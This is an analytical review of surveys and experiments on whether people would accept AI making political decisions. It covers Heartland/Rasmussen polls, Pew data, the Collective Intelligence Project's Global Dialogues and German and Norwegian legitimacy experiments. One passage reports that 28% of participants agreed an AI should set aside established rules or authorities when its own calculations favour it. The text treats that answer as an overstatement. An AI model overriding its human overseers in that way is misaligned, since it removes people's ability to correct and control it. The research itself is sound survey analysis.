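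Kendal's explanation fits the preambles, but these told respondents that many Americans were unhappy with their institutions and may have influenced their answers. The subgroup results fit the explanation less well. Among people who strongly approved of President Trump's performance, 57% supported AI control of policy, compared with 24% of those who strongly disapproved. Conservatives, the most supportive ideological group, were also twice as likely as liberals to expect a better economic future and a happier life than their parents had (37% to 18%). These supporters don't seem to be the most disillusioned people in the sample. Kendal, who told The Washington Times that conservatives have a "more cynical view" of institutions, could reply that approval of Trump is a form of distrust in them.

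### Why support barely fell

Support for giving AI command of every large army was only 6 points lower than support for giving it control of domestic policy, even though command of the armies is a much greater power. Some respondents may think that humans govern badly and might want AI to take over everything, including the armies. Others may not have thought about it much. The questions came one after another with the same structure and answer options, so a bored respondent could easily have ticked the same box three times. The promise of fewer war deaths may also have kept support for the army proposal from being much lower.

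Rasmussen Reports did not publish how many respondents supported all three proposals, which would be the best evidence. The totals are consistent with anywhere from 0% to 35% supporting all three.

Among people aged 25 to 29, support fell from 53% for letting AI make policy to 37% for letting it command militaries, so at least 16% of them must have supported the first but not the second. The drop is too large to be chance, and those people were evidently paying some attention to the questions. Among people aged 35 to 39, support did not fall (27% for policy, 28% for rights and 30% for militaries). Older respondents may have had a settled view that applied to any transfer of power, or they may have just ticked the same box each time.

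### Insincere answers

Some respondents may also not have meant any of their answers. Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* (2024) describes "bogus respondents", who rush through online surveys to collect payment or another reward. Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024) describes others who give false answers for fun.

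Pew tested for false answers in 2022 by asking members of an opt-in sample whether they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. Almost no Americans are, but 12% of respondents under 30 said yes, as did 24% of those identifying as Hispanic. Pew suspects that some of these people falsely claimed to be young or Hispanic to get past screening questions that might have disqualified them from the reward.

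Opt-in polls can be seriously misleading. In December 2023, one found that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that "the Holocaust is a myth". A month later, Pew asked the same question in the same format of a panel it had recruited by randomly sampling home addresses, and only 3% of under-30s agreed. The opt-in poll also found that 48% of young adults thought abortion should be illegal in all or most circumstances, compared with 23% in Pew's survey.

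Rasmussen Reports describes its method as "telephone and online". Its article on the poll does not say how many people answered online or how they were recruited, so the online part may or may not resemble the samples that Pew tested. But the poll measured an unusual attitude and included only people who said they were under 40, both features that Pew warns about. Support for AI control of policy was highest in the groups where Pew has found the most false answers, at 50% among under-30s and 59% among Hispanic respondents, compared with 33% among white respondents. Those differences may be genuine, for instance because young people use AI more.

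Some of the other answers are harder to believe. Of people who said they voted for Kamala Harris in 2024, 13% strongly approved of Trump's performance as president and another 8% somewhat approved. And 26% of self-described conservatives said they had voted for Harris.

Across the background questions, people who chose the answer that Rasmussen Reports lists first were much more likely to choose "strongly support", also the first answer, on AI control of policy.

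| Question | First answer, and strong support among those who gave it | Last answer, and strong support among those who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's performance | Strongly approve: 39% | Strongly disapprove: 12% |
| Importance of religion | Very important: 35% | Not at all important: 9% |
| Currently in higher education | Yes: 35% | No: 15% |
| Met or dated someone from a dating app in the past year | Yes: 33% | No: 14% |
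| Education completed | No high school diploma: 50% | Graduate degree: 18% |
| Place of residence | Urban: 28% | Rural: 13% |

People who clicked the first option for every question would produce this pattern. Youth doesn't explain the result among students, because only 24% of all 18- to 24-year-olds were strongly supportive. Parts of the pattern have other possible explanations: religious people and Trump supporters overlap, some people favour the extreme end of any scale, and only 86 respondents had no high school diploma. The question about the 2024 vote also doesn't fit first-option clicking, as Harris was listed first but her voters were slightly less supportive than Trump's. Still, the pattern makes the 55% among conservatives one of the least reliable figures in the poll, because "very conservative" was the first option in the question about ideology.

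How much could this matter to the totals? Suppose that a share *b* of respondents were insincere and that a share *s* of them chose one of the two "support" answers. Support among the sincere respondents would then be

sincere support = (observed support − *b* × *s*) / (1 − *b*)

Random clicking by insincere respondents would barely change the result for AI control of policy. Two of the five answers were supportive, so random clicking produces 40% support, close to the observed 41%. Insincere respondents would inflate support substantially only if they leaned towards yes, as they did in Pew's submarine question. If 12% of the sample supported everything insincerely, sincere support would be (41 − 12) / 0.88 = 33% for AI control of policy, 27% for rights and 26% for the militaries. If the share were 17.5%, about what it would take to turn Pew's 3% on the Holocaust into 20%, the figures would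 be 28%, 22% and 21%. Correcting for insincerity on that scale would remove a good part of the support but leave a substantial minority in favour.

### A plainer question to a random sample

A few months before the Heartland poll, Pew asked 5,023 adults from its randomly recruited panel what role AI should play in ten areas of life. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports that 60% wanted AI to have no role in "making decisions about how to govern the country". Only 27% wanted it to have a role, most of them a small one, including 4% who wanted a big one. Governing was among the least popular uses on the list. More people supported some role for AI in forecasting the weather (74%) and finding fraud in benefit claims (70%), while fewer supported one in advising people about their faith in God.

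Control over most public policy is surely a big role. Americans aged 18 to 39 make up a little over a third of adults, so even if everyone in Pew's 4% were that age, they would be only about 11% of the age group, compared with Heartland's figure of 41%.

The two polls differ in several ways that could produce such a gap. Pew's question had no preamble and did not ask people to imagine better AI. It also let mildly favourable respondents choose "a small role", whereas Heartland's respondents could only support the whole proposal or not. Heartland surveyed likely voters, while Pew surveyed all adults and used a panel much less prone to insincere answers. The comparison cannot show how much each difference contributed to the gap, but it suggests that few Americans would have volunteered the idea of an AI government before a pollster raised it.

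### Polls from 2026

American polls from September and October 2026 found the public wary of AI, but mostly on questions other than whether to give it political authority. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research of 2,140 adults from a random-sample panel, in which 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a different September poll, in which half of voters thought AI was moving too fast. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

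None of these results can be compared with Heartland's 41%, because a person could hope to be governed by AI one day and also think that companies are building it recklessly.

The same is partly true of superintelligence. In late September the communications firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 1,000 registered voters and defined superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything. Mousicos (2026) reported in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* that 58% opposed companies building it and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it, so at least 19% held both views (58 + 61 − 100). But the first question was about whether to build such a system, and the second was a prediction about human control. The Heartland respondents who supported giving AI power were considering an "advanced" AI, not necessarily a superintelligent one, and authority that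 people would grant deliberately.

In an AP-NORC poll, eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure human control of AI (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Giving AI the power of most lawmakers is hard to reconcile with that view, unless respondents took "control" to mean only that AI should not escape or attack anyone. In the same poll, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well. Many people who distrust politicians on AI must therefore still want humans in charge.

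Heartland's result is still hard to interpret when compared with other polling of the same age group. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026), from June and July, 74% of people aged 18 to 29 thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, the highest share of any age group. In Heartland's poll, half of under-30s wanted AI to control most policy. If both figures described the same people, at least 24% would want the government to regulate AI more and also want AI to control most policy. A voter could consistently hold both views, perhaps by wanting tight rules for AI companies before trusting an AI with anything important, but it seems unlikely that a quarter of young Americans have reasoned their way to that position. Talev's *Youth poll* (2026) reported suspicion, mistrust and fatalism about AI in an August survey of 1,075 people aged 18 to 34.

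Voters can object to AI even in a supporting role. Verasight's *How Americans want AI handled in politics and public life* (2026) found in May that 44.7% of respondents would be less likely to support a candidate whose campaign used AI for tasks such as making advertisements and writing canvassing scripts. But the question was about how humans campaign, and some respondents may have been objecting to deception or laziness.

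The 2026 question closest to Heartland's came from a Blue Rose Research poll, reported by Teslo, in which 59% of Americans rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI. At most 41% therefore accepted the idea or were unsure. This matches Heartland's 41% only by coincidence, because Heartland's figure counts only supporters, all of them under 40. IE University's 2021 figure of 40% for the United States isn't comparable either, because it concerned giving an algorithm some seats, a much milder proposal.

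## Surveys comparing trust in chatbots with trust in elected representatives

IE University and the Heartland Institute asked people to imagine an AI with political power. *Global Dialogues*, a series of online surveys by the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit research organisation, includes questions about the chatbots people already use. Participants have expressed much more trust in chatbots than in elected representatives. The best-known figure is 58%, which the organisation and others have used for three different claims. But when participants in one survey chose how their community should make decisions, only 3.7% wanted an AI to decide for them.

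### How a Global Dialogue works

The organisation launched the Dialogues publicly in Paris in February 2025 and aims to hold one every two months, each with about 1,000 people from 50 to 70 countries. Participants come from Prolific's opt-in panel of people paid to take part in online research. Banks (2025), in *How the Collective Intelligence Project is democratizing AI development*, explains that Prolific gives each region of the world places in proportion to its population. Southeast Asia, for example, has 8.5% of the world's people and gets 8.5% of the places. In regions with many panel members, Prolific also balances the sample by sex and country. In regions with few, the places go to whoever signs up first, so most of a region's participants could come from one or two countries.

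Participants join a session of about half an hour on Remesh, a platform for online group discussion. They answer multiple-choice questions, write replies to open questions in one of seven languages, and vote on other people's replies, which the platform translates. A predictive algorithm then ranks the replies by how widely participants agree with them.

*Democracy and AI*, the Collective Intelligence Project's review of its work in 2025, describes the results as "considered judgments" that people reach after exposure to trade-offs and disagreement. That may be partly true of the answers to the open questions. But participants took part for only half an hour, while a citizens' assembly typically meets for several days and hears from experts. The trust figures also come from fixed-option questions, so it is safer to treat them as ordinary survey answers.

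### How well the participants represent the world

The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* describes the participants as "a representative sample of the globe". However, in its account of Round 9, held in 2026, the Project warns that the Dialogue is not a nationally representative poll. Participants in that round were disproportionately urban and comfortable with technology, and 67% were under 35, compared with well under half of the world's adults.

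Hadfield and Konya (2026), in *The Global Representativeness Index*, measured the fit between the first seven rounds and the world's population. Hadfield works for the organisation, so this is partly a self-assessment, and a frank one. Their score is

score = 1 − ½ × Σ |*pᵢ* − *qᵢ*|

where *pᵢ* is the share of the sample in group *i*, and *qᵢ* is that group's share of the world's population. If a sample were 60% women and 40% men, and the population were split evenly, the score would be 1 − ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.9. A perfect match scores 1.

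The Dialogues averaged 0.99 for gender, 0.83 for continent and 0.60 for country. When Hadfield and Konya divided people by country, gender and age together, the average fell to 0.34. A sample of 1,000 could reach at most 0.79 on that measure, because there are more groups than participants.

Weighting can correct some of the mismatch, but it makes the results less precise. If a group makes up 2% of the sample and 8% of the world, each member counts four times, so a few people can shift the result. Hadfield and Konya calculated that after weighting by country, gender and age, an average round of 1,075 people is only as informative as a random sample of 189. The margin of error for a result near 50% is then 7 points instead of 3. Weighting by country and by urban or rural residence reduces the equivalent sample to 96 people and raises the margin to 10 points, because so few participants live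 in rural areas.

Such weighting also cannot remove an opt-in panel's likely bias towards people at ease with technology. A majority of respondents in Round 6, summarised in the Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*, used AI tools every day for work or personal tasks. The Dialogues are therefore better evidence about young, connected people in many countries than about humanity as a whole.

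### Results by round

The organisation asks participants how much they trust various people and institutions, and whether AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives. The table shows the main published results. A dash means the summary of that round gives no figure.

| Round | Trust AI chatbots | Trust elected representatives | Trust AI companies | AI could make better decisions |
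|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 4 (May 2025) | 58% | 28% | 35% | 38% |
| Round 6 (August 2025) | – | – | – | 38% |
| Rounds 3, 4 and 6 combined | 50% | – | – | 38% |
| Index for 2025 | 55% | – | 34% | 37% |
| Round 9 (2026) | – | – | – | 36.6% |

The Round 4 figures come from Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders*, except those for AI companies, which come from Project Liberty's *Who do you trust more* (2025). The Collective Intelligence Project reports the combined figures in *People are relying on AI for emotional support* and the figures for 2025 as a whole in *How the World Lives with AI*.

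Belief that AI makes better decisions has hardly changed. The Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* reported that agreement rose slightly with each round between March and August 2025, but agreement in Round 9 was slightly lower than in the earlier rounds. All these differences are within the margin of error.

The figures for trust in chatbots are less consistent. If 58% of people trusted them in Round 4 and the average over Rounds 3, 4 and 6 was 50%, the average for Rounds 3 and 6 must have been about 46%. That is hard to reconcile with the figure of 55% for the year. Either trust changes by ten percentage points or more within months, or the organisation did not calculate all of these figures in the same way. The published figures support only a rough estimate that about half to three fifths of participants trust chatbots.

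Zarinah Agnew, the organisation's research director, reports that 56.6% of participants trusted chatbots and 15.5% distrusted them, while 34.6% trusted AI companies and 36.9% distrusted them. Participants rated chatbots on acting "in their best interests" but companies on doing "what is right", which is a broader standard. A company could sell a helpful product and still do wrong by, say, using authors' books without paying. The difference in wording may explain some of the 22-point gap in trust, but probably not all of it.

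*Democracy and AI* reports a result closer to the subject of government, that 28% thought an AI should set aside "established rules or authorities" when its own calculations favour doing so. Taken literally, this answer would mean giving up human oversight whenever an AI disagreed with it. But "established rules" could mean a constitution or a red light in front of an ambulance, and people tend to agree with general statements they have not thought much about. In Round 6, about eight in ten participants preferred AI that asks permission before acting on high-stakes matters such as money or medical care, even if this makes it slower. The 28% is best read as an upper estimate of how many would want an AI to overrule their own government.

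### One number, three claims

The 58% figure appears with these three meanings:

- 58% trust their chatbot to act in their best interests, compared with 28% for elected officials (Tech and Social Cohesion, on Round 4).
- 58% trust chatbots more than elected representatives (the *2025 Global Dialogues Index*).
- 58% think AI could make better decisions on their behalf than local elected representatives (*Democracy and AI*).

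The published results support the claim about best interests. Banks also reports 58% trust in chatbots and, as a separate figure, 30% trust in elected representatives. Project Liberty reports the same 58% alongside 35% trust in AI companies.

The claim about better decisions is almost certainly a mistake. Everywhere else, the organisation reports between 36.6% and 38% on that question, and it says in its summary of Round 6 that the finding has held steady in every round. The word "local" could indicate a separate question, but only if participants think far worse of their local representatives than of their government. *Democracy and AI* contains another careless figure. It reports over 10,000 participants in six dialogues in 2025, while Hadfield and Konya count about 7,500 in the first seven rounds together.

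The two totals do not show whether 58% trust chatbots *more* than representatives, because they do not show how each person compared the two. In Round 4, 58% of participants trusted chatbots and 28% trusted officials, so at least 30% must have trusted chatbots but not officials. Others may have trusted both, or neither, and still ranked chatbots higher. The true share could therefore be 58%, but it would be quite a coincidence if it equalled the share who trust chatbots at all. The claim that "58% trust chatbots more" is probably a shortened form of "58%, compared with 28%". The organisation publishes its raw data, from which anyone could calculate the correct share.

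The error matters because it presents a minority view as a majority one. The Collective Intelligence Project made a similar error in its snapshot, writing that "the global public consistently reported" that AI could make better decisions, although more than six in ten had not agreed. The claim spread to an article excerpted in *Tales from the Attic* (2025), which said that "people believed" chatbots would make better decisions than their elected representatives. CleanTechnica's *Study Suggests People Trust AI More That Government And Social Media* (2026) repeated the 58% as a comparison with representatives, but also gave the 37% figure for better decisions.

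### Round 9: surrender and empowerment

Round 9 surveyed 1,103 participants in 69 countries about AI in democratic life. The Collective Intelligence Project divides the possible uses of AI into "democratic surrender" and "democratic empowerment". In democratic surrender, AI takes over part of a decision, by deciding on people's behalf or by representing them in a debate. In democratic empowerment, AI explains, translates, summarises and shows people how a decision would affect them, while they make the final choice. Empowerment corresponds to the first degree of delegation, in which AI advises. Surrender is a much wider category, ranging from an AI that speaks for someone at a residents' meeting to one that makes the law.

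When asked how they would most like their community to make decisions, 49.7% of respondents chose to decide with the help of an AI that explains the issues. Another 3.7% wanted an AI to decide for them, and 8.4% wanted a human to. The organisation concludes that people want to be empowered to make decisions rather than hand them over.

This is good evidence that few people have AI government as their first choice, but weaker evidence about how many would tolerate it. Only 8.4% chose to have a human decide on people's behalf, which is roughly how an elected council works, yet most people live peacefully with councils. Most participants would presumably rather decide things themselves than hand decisions to anyone else, especially when a survey does not mention how much time that would take.

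Another question offered a choice between an AI that quickly reaches an answer by applying existing rules and a longer meeting in person, and 33.0% preferred the AI. The organisation lists this result under empowerment, but an AI that applies rules and produces the answer is making the decision. Support for letting AI decide was therefore about nine times as high as when the question did not mention time.

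Participants also considered AI in particular roles:

| Role for AI | Share |
|---|---|
| Generate my arguments | 30.6% comfortable |
| Represent my arguments | 26.6% comfortable |
| Attend a meeting in my place | 9.5% comfortable |
| Find common ground whenever it might be useful | 38.0% in favour |
| Make the common ground it finds the basis for new policy or rules | 13.5% in favour |
| Decide the rules everyone lives under | 65.8% say never |
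| Set a criminal sentence | 70.6% say never |

Support falls as the AI moves from preparing a decision to making one. The last two questions asked participants to assume that AI decides more accurately than humans, and about two thirds or more still ruled out letting it decide. For these people, better output legitimacy would not be enough. At least 45% of every demographic group agreed with one explanation for this view, that humans should decide because they have to live with the consequences and the AI does not.

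However, 34.2% did not say that AI should never decide the rules everyone lives under. Some may have been unsure or had minor rules in mind, but the group is far larger than the 3.7% who wanted an AI to decide for their community.

Far more people believed in AI's abilities than wanted it in charge. In the same round, 36.6% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than elected representatives. Even if this group included all of the 3.7% who chose to let AI decide, about nine in ten of its members did not make that choice. The two questions are not perfectly comparable, because one was about representatives and the other about the community, but the difference in wording would need to have a large effect to explain the gap.

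Help from AI was much more popular. Asked whose help they would want with a decision, more participants chose AI than a human for local services (46.7% to 35.8%), spending local taxes (47.8% to 28.0%), everyday administration (45.4% to 27.2%) and rules for online content (40.9% to 22.2%). The question was about assistance, though CleanTechnica took the results to mean that people would rather have an AI agent set tax policy and grant liquor licences. In addition, 77.2% said that a personalised AI report on how a community decision would affect their household would make them more likely to take part in it. But saying so required no commitment, and 48.7% said a main obstacle to taking part was that their view would not change anything, which a better report would not fix.

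Surveys in the UK and Japan, reported in *Is it ok for politicians to use AI?*, found a preference for AI as an assistant similar to that in Prolific's panel. People were open to members of parliament using AI as a tool but strongly opposed to handing it democratic decisions.

### From trusting a chatbot to being governed by it

In the Dialogues, family doctors rank above chatbots for trust, but this does not show that the public wants doctors to govern. People trust doctors to do a doctor's job. Trust in chatbots, whose usual job is to answer one person's questions, likewise does not show that the public wants chatbots to govern.

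Helping one user at a time makes trust easier to earn. Jeff Sebo, a New York University philosopher quoted by CleanTechnica, points out that chatbots are always available and focus entirely on one user, while politicians often seem distant and self-interested. A representative has to choose between people who want different things. Suppose a town is arguing over a bypass. A chatbot can help one resident write an objection and her neighbour write in favour, and both may feel that it acts in their best interests. If it had to decide whether to build the road, it would disappoint one of them, as the council does now. Project Liberty calls the comparison between chatbots and officials "apples-to-oranges" for much the same reason.

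American surveys suggest that people distinguish between an AI that serves them and one that serves everybody. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 28.9% of Americans thought generative AI could operate in the public's best interest, about half the share of participants in Round 4 of the Dialogues who trusted a chatbot to act in their own. The different questions may not explain the whole gap, because the samples also differ, with the Dialogues recruiting so many young and urban people.

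The stakes also differ. Trusting a chatbot with a recipe or a cover letter risks a bad meal or a rejected application, and users can often check the result. Participants in Round 6 ranked chatbots second only to doctors in trust, but almost never let AI handle their money. YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 American adults about a harder task, making ethical decisions. Only 23% trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to do this, while 64% trusted it not much or not at all.

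People who use a chatbot can also ignore its advice, close the window or switch to a competitor, so they can trust it on fairly thin evidence. Citizens cannot opt out of dealing with a government body such as a tax office in the same way. The desire for a way to correct AI was very strong in Round 6, where 94% of people who used AI daily at work wanted a human to step in when it makes a mistake.

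Somebody would also have to build and update an AI used in government, and most participants do not trust AI companies. This is a weak argument for politicians, because slightly more participants in Round 4 trusted AI companies (35%) than elected officials (28%). Someone who trusts neither might prefer a public body to run the AI, or might want no AI in government at all, and the trust figures do not show which.

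Trust in chatbots is still relevant to political authority. The Collective Intelligence Project expects that attitudes to delegation may change, and warns that surrendering decisions to AI could become the default. A busy resident might begin by asking a chatbot to explain a planning dispute, then let it write her comments, and later let it submit comments she hasn't read. She would have handed over most of her part in the decision while still saying in every survey that she opposes letting an AI decide for her.

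## Experiments on AI making political decisions

Survey experiments, which can isolate the effect of who makes a decision, are much rarer than polls. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 works on public attitudes to AI. Nearly 60% relied on surveys and 12.4% on survey experiments. Only 21 of the 251 covered public administration.

### An AI budget for the European Union

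Starke and Lünich (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making*, asked Germans to judge three ways of setting the European Union's annual budget. They preregistered the experiment, publishing their predictions before collecting the data. In April 2019, 612 members of an unpaid opt-in panel completed it. Starke and Lünich dropped 40 who had failed an attention check or answered too quickly. The remaining 572 had an average age of 47, and 59% had been through higher education.

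Each participant read about 250 words on the budget of €160 billion and its aims, such as better transport links and a cleaner environment. Everybody saw the same pie chart of spending. The last part of the text described one of three arrangements, assigned at random:

- **Politicians (182 people).** The European Commission drafts the budget. National governments and the elected European Parliament then debate it, change it if necessary and approve it.
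- **Hybrid (186 people).** An AI at the European Court of Auditors calculates the best way to divide the money, using economic and administrative data. The politicians then debate, change and approve its proposal.
- **AI alone (204 people).** The same AI does the calculation, the Court of Auditors checks the result, and the Commission's president and budget commissioner sign it.

The "AI alone" arrangement still involves an audit and a signature, and the text does not specify whether the two politicians could refuse to sign. Participants noticed that people were involved, rating the role of politicians at 2.63 out of 5, compared with 3.41 for the hybrid and 4.45 for politicians. An arrangement with no people might have scored lower.

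Participants then rated statements from 1 to 5. The statements on input legitimacy were about whether "people like me" could voice opinions and influence the process. For throughput legitimacy, participants rated how fair, satisfactory and appropriate the process was. Starke and Lünich split output legitimacy into two parts: whether the process would achieve the budget's goals and whether participants accepted the decision. The table shows the differences in points, and asterisks mark those unlikely to be due to chance.

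| Rating | Hybrid compared with politicians | AI alone compared with politicians | AI alone compared with hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input legitimacy | −0.26* | −0.49* | −0.23* |
| Throughput legitimacy | −0.07 | −0.35* | −0.28* |
| Achieving the goals | −0.08 | −0.22* | −0.14 |
| Accepting the decision | +0.03 | −0.35* | −0.37* |

AI alone scored lowest on every measure, although its gap with the hybrid on achieving the goals could be due to chance. The results on achieving the goals surprised Starke and Lünich, who had predicted that people would expect AI to do better than politicians. Participants rated AI worse even though the budget was identical in all three texts.

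These effects are modest. Starke and Lünich express them as correlations (*r*), where 0 means the arrangement made no difference. In the comparison of politicians with AI alone, *r* was 0.25 for input legitimacy and between 0.11 and 0.15 for the other measures. Squaring *r* gives the share of the variation in ratings that the arrangement accounts for, about 6% for input legitimacy and 1% to 2% for the rest. Ratings therefore varied far more among participants within the same group than between the groups.

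Politicians scored higher than the AI on input legitimacy, but their score was still very poor, at 1.90 out of 5. That left little room for the AI to score lower, and its score of roughly 1.4 was close to the bottom of the scale.

The low score for AI alone may not be a reaction to AI itself. That text also left out the Parliament and the national governments, so participants who answered that people like them had no influence were describing it accurately. They might have given the same answer about a committee of economists. Starke and Lünich would have needed a fourth text, in which unelected human experts set the budget, to separate the two explanations. The hybrid result is better evidence of an objection to AI, because the elected bodies kept their powers and input legitimacy still fell by a quarter of a point.

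The finding that hybrids match politicians on throughput is also less certain than it sounds. Judging by the published significance level, the true difference could range from 0.27 points in the politicians' favour to 0.12 in the hybrid's. A 0.27-point advantage for politicians would be about as large as the gap between the hybrid and AI alone. All the ratings date from more than three years before ChatGPT's release, when few participants could have had a conversation with an AI.

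### The same measures applied to wind turbines

A larger experiment strengthens the evidence for the hybrid result. In *With AI through the energy crisis?*, Lünich, Roth and Starke (2026) used nearly the same measures with 1,205 Germans, whom a commercial panel had selected to match the population on age, gender and education. The decision was where to build onshore wind turbines. In the hybrid version, an AI proposed sites using technical data and information about local acceptance, and the sites needed a regional authority's approval. In the human version, a citizens' council proposed the sites to the same authority.

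The hybrid again scored lower on input legitimacy, by 0.23 points. The difference on throughput legitimacy was 0.01 points, and this time the margin of error rules out a gap of much more than 0.1 in either direction. There was no clear difference in achieving the goals or accepting the decision.

The comparison favored humans because the human version included a citizens' council, which German planners do not routinely consult. Lünich and colleagues acknowledge that the gap in input legitimacy may reflect the council more than the AI, and that comparing AI with ordinary planning might show a smaller gap.

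The setting seems to have mattered more than the use of AI. On the same three statements about influence, AI-assisted planning of wind turbines scored about 2.8, while EU politicians deciding without AI scored 1.90. The comparison is rough because the samples differ, but people probably feel closer to a regional planning decision than to a budget negotiated in Brussels.

Lünich and colleagues also tested whether a sense of emergency makes people more willing to involve AI. Half the participants read a quotation from Robert Habeck, then Germany's economics minister, describing energy as a weapon. The quotation had no detectable effect on any rating. But this was a weak test, because Russia had invaded Ukraine five months earlier and many participants already saw energy as a security matter.

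This study appeared in 2026, but the participants answered in July and August 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT. It also had no version in which an AI decided alone. It therefore cannot show whether people who now use chatbots every day would still give a lower rating to an AI that sets a budget.

### Officials who use AI

Both German experiments asked about a process, whereas König and Arnesen asked Norwegians about the person running it. Their preregistered experiment had 4,569 participants and is summarised in *Er norsk offentlig sektor klar for KI-revolusjonen?* (2025), a conference page of the Norwegian research project fAIrgov. Participants read about either a public servant dividing money among schools or a teacher assessing students, each working with or without help from AI.

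Using AI made both of them seem less warm and less competent, and people who saw them that way found the decision-making less acceptable. The effect was stronger for the teacher, who deals with citizens directly. If that pattern holds more widely, a finance ministry could use AI with less damage to its reputation than a school or a welfare office.

This looks inconsistent with the German finding that hybrids do about as well as politicians on throughput and output, but the difference may come from the questions each study asked. A budget process can seem equally fair with or without AI, while an official who relies on AI seems less skilled than one who works without it.

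### When the decision goes against people

The text in the EU experiment doesn't mention anyone who loses out, such as a region that gets less money or a farmer whose subsidy ends. Real politics often produces losers, and political scientists call their willingness to accept a decision they opposed "losers' consent."

Chugunova and Luhan's *Ruled by Robots* (2024) reports an online experiment in which a human or an algorithm redistributed participants' income. More than 60% of participants preferred the algorithm, but they rated human decisions more favourably. Their ratings depended mainly on their own material interests and ideals of fairness, according to the University of Portsmouth's *Ruled by robots*. They tolerated decisions that followed a recognisable principle of fairness, even one they did not share, but reacted very badly to decisions that followed none. The Max Planck Institute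 for Innovation and Competition (2022) concluded that an algorithm has to apply such principles consistently to "live up to the expectations".

People can recognise the principle behind a division of money more easily than the principle behind most political decisions. Someone who wanted equal shares can see that the algorithm rewarded effort instead, and can accept that. But a budget that cuts rail subsidies and raises research spending follows no single principle that the people who lose out could recognise.

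Attitudes to wind power also mattered in the wind turbine experiment. Each one-point increase in favourability towards wind power was associated with a 0.88-point increase in acceptance of the decision, while replacing the citizens' council with an AI changed acceptance by less than 0.1 points. This is partly to be expected, because accepting the decision meant accepting more wind turbines. Still, it suggests that supporters of a policy would not mind much if AI helped to carry it out. Opponents might use the AI as another argument against the policy.

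In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) asked 181 online workers to vote on proposals such as a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour. They designed the study so that every participant saw decisions that went against their stated preference. An AI had interviewed some of the participants by voice for about 45 minutes about their lives and opinions, then predicted how much each interviewee would support the proposals. Some participants could explore a chart of these predictions and listen to clips in which other people described relevant experiences.

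Participants who used the chart found the decisions more legitimate than those who did not, and they reported more trust in the process and more understanding of others. But the AI only interviewed people and arranged their stories, and a majority vote decided the result. Hearing why other people disagree may well explain most of the difference, and a human team could in principle collect the same stories, though far more slowly. The losing side also had little at stake, because no participant's wages changed.

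### A day of discussion in Norway

Most people judge AI in government without knowing much about it, so their opinions might change if they learned more. Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector*, tested this in Norway with a Deliberative Poll, in which citizens answer a survey, learn about a subject, discuss it and answer again. In June and September 2022, 118 participants read information material, talked in small groups and questioned experts. A control group of 89 answered the same survey twice without deliberating in between.

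The questions were about whether the authorities should be open to using AI for three kinds of decision. Answers ran from 1 (very strongly opposed) to 7 (very strongly in favour), with 4 as neutral. The study's supplement, *Knowledge and Support for Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2024), gives the averages:

| Decision | Deliberated: before | Deliberated: after | Control: before | Control: after |
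|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where to settle refugees | 4.28 | 5.22 | 4.19 | 4.26 |
| Whom to invite to a meeting about returning to work after sick leave | 4.32 | 5.17 | 4.00 | 4.06 |
| Whom to release on parole | 3.58 | 4.49 | 3.49 | 3.42 |

Support rose by 0.8 to 1.0 points more among those who deliberated than in the control group. That is a large change for one day, and it turned mild opposition to AI in parole decisions into mild support. Parole remained the least popular of the three uses, as it was in IE University's 2024 survey.

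The day combined reading, discussion and expert answers, so any of them could have produced the change. A different set of experts might also have led to a different result. The participants were not typical citizens. The research team recruited 207 of 24,001 people drawn at random from the population, and 61% of those recruited had higher education, compared with 36% of those who did not take part. All three decisions are single cases, at most the third degree of delegation. Someone can support an algorithm after learning that it places refugees in towns where they find work, without becoming more supportive of AI that writes refugee law.

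Another Norwegian study on fAIrgov's page surveyed 4,206 citizens, 1,898 elected representatives and 2,979 public administrators. Administrators reported knowing the most about AI and were the most supportive of using it to resettle refugees. Citizens reported knowing the least and were the most sceptical. This fits the idea that knowledge raises support, but the groups may also differ because administrators would use the AI, while citizens would be affected by it.

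Arnesen, Tai and Serban write in *Deliberation and AI Optimism* that it is still unclear how such shifts in opinion vary between demographic groups. They are studying this with participants from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States.

### The AI penalty in citizens' deliberation

Some researchers hope AI could also help run citizens' discussions, for example by summarising thousands of comments, too many for a moderator to read. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, found that this prospect puts people off. In February 2025, they ran a preregistered experiment with 1,850 Germans selected to match the adult population.

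Each person read descriptions of six tasks in an online discussion, drawn at random from a list of twelve. Three of the six, also chosen at random, were attributed to AI and the other three to humans. The tasks included choosing a balanced group of participants, summarising contributions, checking facts, flagging disruptive behaviour and translating. None of the tasks had AI make the final decision, though choosing who takes part or which topics to discuss is a real power.

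When AI did the task instead of humans, the share of people willing to take part fell from 47.4% to 40.0%, and the share who expected a good-quality discussion fell from 56.9% to 47.5%. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call this drop the "AI penalty". It applied to summarising and organising arguments, which specialists consider the most promising uses of AI, but people rated AI about as highly as humans for checking facts.

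Jungherr and Rauchfleisch also asked people who had shown no interest in at least one AI-run format to explain why. They used a language model to sort the 761 answers. The reason was distrust or fear of AI in 45% of them and a preference for dealing with humans in 13%.

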